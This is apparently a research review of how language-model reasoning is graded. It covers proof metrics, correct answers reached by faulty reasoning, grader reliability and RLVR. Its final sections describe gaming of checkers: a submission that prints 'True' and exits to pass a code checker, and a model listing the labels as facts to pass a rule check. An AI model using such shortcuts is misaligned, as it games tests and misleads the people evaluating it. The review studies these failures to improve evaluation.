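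The model's main weakness was choosing among valid steps. In its failed proofs, the first step that departed from the reference proof was most often misleading but strictly valid and atomic. In one question, the model was told that Alex is a zumpus and had to decide whether Alex is hot. The reference proof moves up four levels of the hierarchy to "Alex is a dumpus" and then uses the fact that dumpuses are not hot. The model correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus" but continued to the top of the hierarchy. It then invented a rule that took it back near the bottom and finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

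This is the difference between *local correctness*, where each step follows from earlier ones, and *global correctness*, where the steps together establish the conclusion. The model's first step past the dumpus was locally correct, but it led away from the answer. The model sometimes returned to the correct path after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer it stayed off that path. Neither self-consistency nor worked examples of backtracking search made a significant difference.

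Saparov and He also compared the four metrics with *label accuracy*, the share of questions the model correctly answered "True" or "False". Across the 48 experiments, valid accuracy, the most permissive metric, tracked label accuracy best, "skip" accuracy came second, and strict and broad accuracy tracked it poorly. They concluded that strict accuracy may underestimate a model's reasoning, that valid accuracy is the most appropriate of the four, and that label accuracy is also a good measure of reasoning.

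### Does agreement with labels favour the permissive metric?

Agreement with labels can support a metric only if a model has to reason to get the labels right. Saparov and He found that the first version of their questions failed this condition. InstructGPT, their name for text-davinci-002, predicted the labels almost perfectly because only one sentence in the context mentioned the property in question. In the Fae example, a model can answer by checking whether "not" comes before "herbivorous". To prevent this, Saparov and He added a distractor sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept. In the question about Alex, the distractor is "Every yumpus is hot".

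The distractor stops the word search from working, but a model that guesses is still right half the time. There is also another clue in the distractor, because the unrelated concept appears in only one sentence, while the relevant one also appears in sentences about the hierarchy. A program could exploit this by ignoring any concept mentioned only once. There is no evidence that the GPT-3 models used this shortcut, and text-davinci-002's poor results on the hardest questions suggest that it did not do so reliably.

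The argument also requires that the metric and the labels can differ. Under the printed procedure, any derivation that states the correct conclusion counts as correct for "skip" and valid accuracy. A model that states the correct conclusion will usually also give the correct label, so these two metrics nearly duplicate label accuracy. Strict and broad accuracy, which do not count a conclusion alone as correct, are the two metrics that tracked the labels poorly.

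One result fits this explanation well. On five-hop questions about fictional concepts, with the context in the harder order, valid proof accuracy was 54.5%, which Saparov and He describe as falling to chance. Chance is 50% for a true-or-false label, but it would be close to zero for a metric that really tested proofs, because a random series of sentences almost never forms a proof.

Skipped steps could have produced the same pattern. A five-hop reference has 11 sentences. If 2% of a model's sentences skip a step, independently, about a fifth of its derivations contain at least one skip, and all of those fail strict accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require counting, among the proofs that pass "skip" accuracy but fail strict accuracy, how many leave out a line and how many jump straight to the conclusion.

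The correlation is also between averages, so label accuracy and proof accuracy can both fall as questions get longer even if the two measures differ on many individual derivations. Saparov and He also use the labels and the metric to support each other. Their definitions alone show that strict accuracy rejects some sound derivations, but their experiments don't show that the most permissive metric is the best measure of sound reasoning.

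### When a skipped step hides a gap

People often skip steps, and a derivation that included every step would be tedious to read. Skipping a step is harmless if a reader can restore it from the written steps and the facts the task supplies, but it hides a gap in the reasoning if the missing step was a guess or relied on something the task did not allow.

A model that writes "Fae is a mammal" directly after "Fae is a cat" may have combined two sentences from the context, or it may have relied on knowing from training that cats are mammals. The text alone does not always show which, and only the first is legitimate if the task is to reason from the context. With true ontologies, text-davinci-002 did as well on five-hop questions as on three-hop ones, apparently because it could use its knowledge of the world to skip hops. Invented words such as "wumpus" remove the ambiguity because a model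 has no prior knowledge of them. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) uses ontologies from real fields, which makes its tasks more realistic but lets models use prior knowledge again.

Models can also carry out steps that they don't write down. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained small models to name the next step of a proof with no written reasoning. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell which next step leads to the goal. When they raised the lookahead gradually during training, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256, compared with 45% when they used the same amount of computation but no gradual increase. An unwritten step may therefore have been computed rather than guessed, though this ability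 took specialised training and improved more slowly as training went on.

A checker can't observe this hidden work, but it can limit how much it fills in. The PrOntoQA procedure already counts the rule applications that each sentence needs. A designer could have the checker accept a sentence that needs two and reject one that needs ten, which would allow a missing line but not a bare conclusion. The designer would still have to judge where to set the limit.

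Whether a skipped step counts as an error can be a close call, as an example in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) shows. Alice buys 3,600 acorns for nine times the $6,000 that Bob paid, and the question is what she paid per acorn. One solution calculates 9 × 6,000 = 54,000 and then gives the price as 15. The judge model's instructions treat this as an error because the solution doesn't show the division, but they accept a version that includes 54,000 ÷ 3,600 = 15. Most adults could fill in the missing line in seconds, but a teacher who is testing division would want to see it. The strict-grader prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires justification for "non-trivial" claims and instructs the judge, "Do not fill in gaps yourself," but it leaves the judge to decide what is trivial.

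Steps can be too small as well as too large. In the evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' written proofs with the proof assistant Lean, experts compared each step with a marking scheme. If a student's step was finer than the item in the scheme, they marked it incorrect even when it was mathematically valid. Whether a step counts as canonical therefore depends partly on how the reference's writer divided the work. *PCRLLM* (2025) avoids this mismatch by making the model write its inferences in the smallest steps and in a fixed format. It then grades the steps and the links between them separately and multiplies the two grades.

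### Sound steps and failed proofs in later models

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is one of several later projects that build on PrOntoQA. It keeps validity and atomicity but replaces utility with *relevance*. A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. Relevance is easier to apply than utility because it needs no reference proof, but it is weaker. If a model concludes that Fae is a mammal and then uses this to conclude that Fae is a vertebrate, the first step is relevant even if both steps lead away from the goal.

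Zhou and colleagues also scored whole solutions, counting how many had no faulty step at all. The models saw a few worked examples first.

| Measure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, PrOntoQA | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Label accuracy, hardest of four benchmarks | 58.3% | 77.3% |
| Solutions with every step valid | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| Solutions with every step relevant | 56.2% | 33.8% |
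| Solutions with every step atomic | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The share of solutions with only valid steps was far below the share with correct labels, even on the hardest benchmark. Some of this gap may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with manual checks on just over 98% of 200 steps. If it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, it would fail about a quarter of flawless 15-step solutions, which is too few to explain scores of 7.6% and 13.1%. The measure is also harsher than any of the PrOntoQA metrics, because a single invalid step fails a solution even if that step is off the path.

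Training can also improve one of the three properties while worsening another. When Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on derivations in ordinary language, the share of solutions with only valid steps rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, but the share with only relevant steps fell from 17.4% to 8.5%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) stays closer to valid proof accuracy. An automated theorem prover tests each step, and the program collects the steps that passed and added something new. If those steps settle the conclusion, the solution contains a valid proof path. The prover tests each step against the original premises instead of the preceding steps, so it too can credit a step that skips several inferences.

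*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Saparov also worked on, tests proof planning more directly by asking models only for the next step of a proof where several are available. This isolates utility, because every branch offers a valid step but only one leads to the goal. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled near 1/2 with two branches and near 1/4 with four, as it would if the models were guessing. If a benchmark reported only the two-branch score, the models would get about 50%, probably by chance.

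R1's written reasoning shows how such failures happen. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave it the same kind of problem as a graph, asked it to find a path between two points, and read 20 cases where it wrongly reported that there was none. In 15 cases it had overlooked a necessary link partway along the path, and in the other 5 it had missed a whole branch at the start. Its later steps were consistent with one another but explored the wrong part of the graph. A checker that only tested whether each step fitted the previous ones would have found a single mistake, or possibly none, since the mistake was an omission.

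Newer models still lose accuracy on deeper problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on questions whose deepest level averages 95 rules and 268 facts. As depth increased, accuracy fell more sharply on provable statements than on unprovable ones, which the paper connects with a conservative bias in the models. This bias makes labels easier to get right by accident, because a model that answers "not provable" after failing to find a proof is correct whenever no proof exists, even if its search was poor.

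In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a small formal language. Their checker ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. Leading models often had a good overall strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out, nearly the reverse of the 2022 result, where planning was the weaker skill. The tasks differ enough to explain this, since PrOntoQA needs only modus ponens, whereas a language for natural deduction has many rules to misapply. Models also often rejected a faulty inference when they saw it in isolation, although they had used the same inference in their own proofs.

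Training on a checker's verdicts could in principle improve individual steps without improving whole proofs. Samineni and colleagues studied this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with RLVR. They call a derivation *coherent* if it contains no identifiable errors, and *valid* if it is logically sound as a whole. Coherence is necessary for validity but not sufficient. On problems the model solved only after training, the share with a coherent derivation rose from 0% to about 85%. On problems it solved both before and after, the share rose to as much as 96%.

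The 0% follows from the scoring rule. Samineni and colleagues counted a derivation as coherent only if its final answer was correct, so before training the model could only score 0% on problems it got wrong. The judge, GPT-4o, was also unreliable. It classified 57.8% of a hand-labelled test set correctly, but always answering "no error" would have scored 50%, because half of the set had no errors. Samineni and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve local coherence without producing valid or correct solutions. The distinction is sound, but the experiment can't demonstrate it, because derivations with wrong answers could not count as coherent.

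## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A checker that compares only final answers accepts every unsupported answer, meaning a correct one that the written derivation does not establish. Models reach such answers in several ways:

- **Chance.** The model guesses, or its faulty working happens to end at the reference answer. A training example in *Beyond Correctness* asks for the fewest weighings that identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing 1 + 2 grams against 3 + 5 grams, which would not balance even if every coin were genuine. It still ends with the right answer, 2, which is easy to guess because few numbers are plausible.
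- **Errors that cancel.** A mistake has no effect because of a second mistake or a feature of the problem. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a model that had to undo a three-part movement of a point six times. It counted each part as a whole movement, so it undid only two. Because two movements return any point to where it started, undoing two gives the same result as undoing six.
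- **Recall.** The model has met the answer in training and attaches steps that don't lead to it. In an example from Mang and colleagues' grading instructions, a solution solves a wrong equation to get *x* = −827, and the next line gives the correct *x* = 73.
- **An unproved pattern.** The model spots a rule, tests a few cases and assumes the rest. Asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every *n*, one model tried a pair, checked only *n* = 1 and declared it the only solution, which was correct.

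Only correct answers reached by chance are lucky in the strict sense, because another attempt would probably fail. The other causes can produce the same correct answer every time. A model can keep recalling a memorised answer, and a method whose errors cancel will keep working on that problem. A pattern can also be good evidence for an answer without being proved.

### The arithmetic of guessing

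Suppose that a model solves a problem soundly with probability *s*, and that a sound solution always ends in the right answer. When the model does not solve the problem, it still reaches the right answer with probability *g*. The checker then accepts a share *s* + *g*(1 − *s*) of its solutions, and the unsupported share of those is

*g*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *g*(1 − *s*)).

*Beyond Correctness* splits the expected training reward in the same way. With *g* fixed at 0.05, the formula gives:

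| Solve rate *s* | Accepted solutions | Unsupported share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 6.0% | 83% |

The model guesses equally well in every row, but sound solutions become rarer as the problems get harder, so lucky guesses make up more of the accepted answers. Harder problems can also have answers that are harder to guess, which lowers *g*, but the unsupported share still rises if *g* falls more slowly than *s*. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the unsupported share at *s* = 0.1 would be 69%.

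Lucky guesses are more likely to count as solutions when a model gets more attempts. Researchers often report *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled solutions has the right answer. If a model cannot solve a problem but has a probability *g* of guessing the answer on each independent attempt, its chance of guessing correctly at least once is 1 − (1 − *g*)*ᵏ*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. A program that picks uniformly among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem has an average accuracy of 0.1%, but its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

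### What hand grading has found

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) did an early hand check of Minerva, a Google model that is now far out of date. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. The share of correct answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average, weighted by how often the model was right at each level, was 8%.

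The samples are small. The rates are all consistent with 20 correct answers per level. If that is the sample size, the 30% is 6 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The evidence that the rate rises with difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it rises.

Minerva's pass@256 on MATH, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 samples had the correct final answer, was 84.5%. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems on which the majority vote was wrong and only one sample was correct, and estimated that the reasoning did not support the answer in 30% of those correct samples. Excluding unsupported answers, they estimated that pass@256 was above 68%. Minerva scored 27.6% with a single sample, so at least 70% of the gain from extra samples remained after the correction.

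Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied the effect of extra samples. Their annotators looked for missing essential steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. In one solution with a correct final answer, the model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.31758. The correct value is about 3.847.

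Wang and colleagues found unsupported answers in every model, dataset and sampling method they tried. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of unsupported answers was higher on harder benchmarks. On AIME problems, Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, had a higher share of them than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly because it skipped reasoning and made logical errors more often.

Wang and colleagues also compared pass@*k* with *best-of-N*, in which a reward model trained to score solutions picks one of *N* samples. Pass@*k* was much higher than best-of-*N* when a program compared final answers, but the gap was smaller under hand grading. Many of the extra problems that pass@*k* counted as solved had no sound solution for the reward model to pick. They did not test models that write long chains of thought, as most leading models now do.

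*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The study left out multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing. For each of the 237 solutions, it recorded whether the final answer was right and identified the first false step, if any.

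Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. Most of these errors did not affect the argument. Eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that left the requested conclusion unchanged. Only two of the 154 solutions (1.3%) had no valid argument for the answer. In one of these, the task was to count the values in a list that were below 14, and the solution relied on the false claim that each non-zero value occurred exactly twice. The values it treated as identical were about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

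These figures also give a rough estimate of *g*. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had wrong answers and 2 had right answers without a valid argument, so *g* is about 2/85, or 2.4%. At that rate, a model that solved 10% of the questions would have an unsupported share of about 17%. The 1.3% therefore partly reflects how many questions these models could solve. That figure may also be too low, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unjustified claim as an error. A recalled answer with a few vague but true sentences could be marked error-free.

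Mang and colleagues report much higher rates for strong models, but on a set of 32 questions they chose for this purpose. A small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and its reasoning was faulty every time it did. The unsupported share of correct answers was 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. A model can get every question in the set right by an unsound route, so these are not base rates. They do show that stronger models of 2025 sometimes took such routes too.

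### Miracle Steps and recalled answers

Mang and colleagues chose the 32 questions while studying Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with RLVR. With four annotators, they sorted its unsupported answers into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
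| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

The most common type is one of the least serious, since a solver can often repair it with one extra line. *Miracle Steps*, where the correct expression suddenly appears after invalid or unrelated steps, are harder to explain.

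Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce these answers without reasoning by making it give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most probable candidates. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, whereas 64 random picks from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include it 6.4% of the time. The model's candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types. If the test used the 21 cases in the table, that difference amounts to about four problems.

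Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes, but they describe the link as a correlation, and there are other explanations. Exact memory alone would not explain why the candidates for a problem whose answer is 809 also included 807, 808 and 810. The model may also have done part of the calculation without writing it down, as Huang and colleagues' small models learned to do with proofs. The written derivation would then still fail to support the answer, but the answer would not be a guess.

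Changing the numbers in a problem can help separate these explanations, because a memorised answer will then be wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers of 20 problems that Minerva had solved by majority vote, and its accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals. They also searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for 100 of its most confidently solved problems and found none. Both results are evidence against memorisation as the main source of Minerva's score. They don't settle where Miracle Steps come from, because the study used problems with stable correct answers rather than ones with faulty derivations.

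### Scoring the same solutions by answer and by steps

The two ways of scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a correct answer and a correct derivation. If *c* of *G* samples have the right answer, and *d* of those also have a correct derivation, the two estimates are

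- pass@*k* = 1 − (*G* − *c* choose *k*) / (*G* choose *k*)
- CoT-Pass@*k* = 1 − (*G* − *d* choose *k*) / (*G* choose *k*).

If two of eight samples have the right answer, and only one of those two has a correct derivation, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the same model after RLVR. On pass@*k*, the original model caught up with the trained one as *k* increased, and sometimes overtook it. Some researchers had taken this pattern to mean that RLVR only makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already produce. On CoT-Pass@*k*, however, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every *k* up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the original model needed only a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on a benchmark with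 many physics problems.

The guessing formula makes their explanation plausible, since even random guesses would do well on the AIME with 1,024 attempts. But Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the derivations, and its errors also accumulate over many samples. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unsupported answers, independently, and a model produces 20 of them for a problem, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Such errors would help the original model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead. However, if the original model writes shorter solutions, a judge that rejects sound but terse ones could exaggerate the lead. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each derivation several times, and the trained model still scored highest when every check had to pass. But one model can repeat the same mistake across checks, so the existence of the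 lead is more certain than its size.

### How reliable are graders of steps?

Human graders often disagree about where a derivation goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics experiment, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step was the first false one. In the main experiment, the human labels and those from a debate between two models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with correct answers but false steps.

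Yeadon and colleagues then tested eight models as graders. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions a grader flags and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Without the reference answer, the models scored between 52.5% and 84.4%. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of clean ones. Even Fable 5 is not accurate enough to count rare cases, because wrongly flagging 3.9% of the 130 clean solutions gives about five false alarms, more than the two solutions that lacked a valid argument.

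Giving the graders the reference answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%, but they got better at finding errors only in solutions with wrong answers. Among the 24 solutions with correct answers but false steps, the share they flagged fell from about 52% to 44%, which could be due to chance. A program that flagged a solution only when its answer differed from the reference would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, higher than Fable 5's without the reference, but would flag none of the 24.

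To test this dependence, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the graders false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the graders flagged the solution 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference. When a false reference contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58.0 points more often, and in 82.9% of the new flags they blamed a step in the middle of the derivation. Yeadon and colleagues also judged 16 of the 99 benchmark references they examined closely to be incorrect or physically defective.

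This makes unsupported answers particularly hard to find, because they always match a correct reference. Mang and colleagues also showed their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference answer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of faulty solutions it finds, was 0.90 against expert labels. They gave the judge a list of the six types of error and asked it why a faulty process had still given the right answer, which may have made it less inclined to accept a matching answer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at detecting such cases.

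A grader can reach a correct verdict without sound reasons for it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. A test of graders that records only verdicts therefore has the same weakness as a benchmark that records only final answers.

The definition of an error can matter more than the grader. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tells the grader to reject a solution for a single unjustified bound, or for a theorem applied without checking its conditions. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, let annotators overlook minor errors. The next table compares published rates and includes the definition used for each.

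| Source | Solutions | Grader | What counts | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva, MATH | Researchers | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RLVR | Claude | Any flaw | 26.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three 2026 models, physics | People and models | Any false step | 15.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same solutions | People and models | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% |

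The two physics rows describe the same solutions, so the change of definition alone reduces the share by a factor of twelve.

### Training on the steps as well as the answer

RLVR gives an unsupported answer the same reward as a sound solution. Wen and colleagues argue that it should still favour sound derivations on average. The training method they analyse, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to a problem and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation *σ*. A positive advantage makes similar solutions more likely. Let *p* be the share of correct derivations, and let correct and faulty derivations reach the right answer with probabilities *α* and *β*. In a large group, their average advantages are

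- correct derivations: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*
- faulty derivations: −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*.

Suppose that sound derivations reach the right answer with probability *α* and faulty ones with probability *β*. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a derivation's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. If *α* is greater than *β*, the average advantage is positive for sound derivations and negative for faulty ones. When a fraction *p* = 0.1 of derivations are sound, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.05, these averages are about 2.4 and −0.3. A faulty derivation that reaches the right answer also gets 2.4, but most faulty derivations reach a wrong answer and get a negative advantage.

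This reasoning applies well to chance hits, but less well to the other causes of unsupported answers. If a model can reliably recall an answer, or if its errors always cancel on that problem, *β* is close to *α* and the penalty almost disappears. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR can reinforce faulty derivations in such cases. When they repeated the training, their model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but their judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

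Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for a correct answer with a score for the whole derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each problem, meant to suit any valid method, and they trained a small model to score derivations against these schemes. On the 2024 AIME, verified pass@1,024 was 62.6%, compared with 26.7% after ordinary RLVR. This measure requires Gemini to accept the derivation as well as the answer. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors, which the table calls outcome irrelevance, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes.

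Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the training examples and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. Mang and colleagues checked by hand and found no sign that Gemini favoured their model. Ordinary pass@1,024 also provides evidence that does not depend on Gemini's judgment. Adding the reported gaps back to the verified scores puts it at about 84% with the marking schemes and 58% without them. The lower figure is below the 64% expected from random numbers, so a score at that level is no evidence of reasoning. The marking schemes do not fully solve the problem, because 17.6% of the solutions that scored full marks were still unsupported.

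*Beyond Correctness* uses step scores to choose training examples instead of adding the scores to the reward. A *process reward model* scores each step of the sampled solutions, and the method keeps the correct solutions with the highest average scores, along with a similar number of incorrect ones. In a test on 2,000 samples, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is only moderately selective. The flawed share of the correct solutions would fall from 26.3% to about 18%, and roughly two-thirds of the discarded solutions would be sound.

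Discarding sound solutions does little harm in training, because the model can produce more. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, filtering raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.9% to 51.7%, and Claude found flaws in 6% of solutions with correct answers, compared with 8% without filtering. Ordinary RLVR seems to have removed most of the flaws, as Wen and colleagues' argument implies, although the figures before and after training may come from different problems. Adding the step scores to the reward lowered accuracy to 47.3%, because the model learned to write long, repetitive derivations that raised its average step score without helping it solve the problems.

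## Shortcuts that satisfy the checker but not the task

In a well-known number puzzle, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once. The player may use only the four basic operations and brackets. With 2, 5, 7 and 10, one solution is (7 − 5) × (10 + 2). Suppose a benchmark stores this expression as its reference. Three possible checkers would treat six submissions as follows.

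| Submission | Same as the reference, in any order | Value is 24 | Value is 24 and each number appears once |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 5) × (10 + 2) | accept | accept | accept |
| (2 + 10) × (7 − 5) | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 + 5 + 7 + 10 | reject | accept | accept |
| 7 × 2 + 10 | reject | accept | reject |
| 24 | reject | accept | reject |
| 5 × 7 − 10 − 2 | reject | reject | reject |

The second checker accepts "24", which uses none of the four numbers. Comparing submissions with the reference prevents this, but it also rejects 2 + 5 + 7 + 10, a valid solution that can't be reordered into the stored one. The third checker compares the numbers in the submitted expression with 2, 5, 7 and 10 before evaluating it, so it rejects "24" without needing a stored solution.

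Submitting "24" is a shortcut rather than a lucky answer because it passes the value check on every puzzle whose target is 24. Suppose a model combines the four numbers at random and reaches 24 in 5% of puzzles. Its chance of passing ten puzzles in a row is about 10⁻¹³, while submitting "24" passes all ten. A researcher can therefore tell luck from a shortcut by applying the same method to new problems.

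A repeatable fault in a checker doesn't always give a model a useful shortcut. The tolerance fault that Xin found makes the checker accept off-by-one answers whenever the reference answer is large enough, but a model still has to work out nearly the right answer to benefit from it.

### Checking the object instead of the stored answer

Legality tests also suit problems that ask for a mathematical object. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, half of which ask for a concrete object, such as a colouring or a graph, as well as a proof. A language model drafts a short Python checker for each of these 50 problems. Human reviewers then consider, among other things, whether the code tests for a class of valid objects or only for the stored answer.

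One problem involves 1,089 stations on a mountainside, numbered from lowest to highest, and two cable-car companies. Each company must run 1,056 cars, each going from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars may share a start or a finish, and a car that starts higher must also finish higher. The task is to arrange the cars so that no pair of stations is linked by both companies, either directly or through intermediate stations.

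In the stored solution, company A divides the stations into blocks of 33 and links each station to the next one up in its block. Company B links each station to the one 33 places higher. Two stations in the same block are fewer than 33 places apart, so the companies never link the same pair.

The checker counts the cars, tests the conditions on starts and finishes, finds every pair of stations that each company links, and rejects the submission if any pair appears twice. It does not compare submissions with the stored solution, so it would also accept the same arrangement with the companies swapped, for example. Zhang and colleagues use the stored solution to test the checker, which must accept it before the problem enters the benchmark. This test catches some checkers that are too strict but none that are too permissive, so the reviewers also ask whether the code rejects plausible invalid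 objects. They then confirm that the object task preserves the original problem, because a sound checker can test the wrong claim, as can happen with formal proofs.

Even this careful design has gaps:

- The checker rejects a valid arrangement if the model describes it in a different notation.
- The instructions reveal the number 1,056. The accompanying proof problem asks for the smallest number of cars that always forces a shared link, which is one more, so a model can guess the answer without an argument. The separate grading of proofs limits what it gains.
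- The printed code runs the submission as Python and passes it if the program prints "True". A submission that printed "True" and then ended the program would pass without containing any cable cars, unless something outside the checker blocked it.

The last gap would work as a shortcut on every problem whose checker has the same structure. A legality test therefore has to cover the software as well as the mathematics.

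### Why rule-finding tasks need an extensional check

Defining a legal answer is harder when the task is to find a general rule. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLR-Bench, a benchmark of about 19,000 such tasks. A program generates each task in four stages.

1. It chooses a hidden rule, such as "the train has a red car".
2. It generates trains whose cars have a colour, a length, a type of wall and, in harder tasks, other attributes.
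3. It labels a train eastbound if the rule holds and westbound if it does not, and continues until it has equal numbers of each. The easiest tasks have two trains and the hardest have 32.
4. It gives the model the descriptions and labels, and asks for the shortest rule that separates the two groups.

The model writes its answer in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rule about red cars is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

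which means "T is eastbound if T has a car C and C is red".

There are many ways to write this rule. A model can swap the two conditions or use different letters, and more complicated rules have more variants. The checker therefore runs the model's rule on the listed trains and looks only at the resulting labels. This is an *extensional check*. If *B* is the set of facts about the trains, *H* the model's rule, *E*⁺ the set of statements that the eastbound trains are eastbound, and *E*⁻ the set of such statements about the westbound trains, the checker accepts *H* when

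- *B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺, and
- *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Other benchmarks do the same. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), for example, counts a task as solved if the model's formula matches every training label.

An extensional check shows only that two rules agree on the listed examples, not that they are equivalent. More examples make an accidental match less likely. If an unrelated rule labels each train correctly half the time, independently, it has a 1 in 4 chance of fitting two trains but about a 1 in 4 billion chance of fitting 32. But adding examples doesn't help against a model that copies the labels.

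### Listing the trains, and how renaming exposes it

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models copying the labels in two ways. On one task, GPT-5 mini wrote a plain list of facts:

`eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). …`

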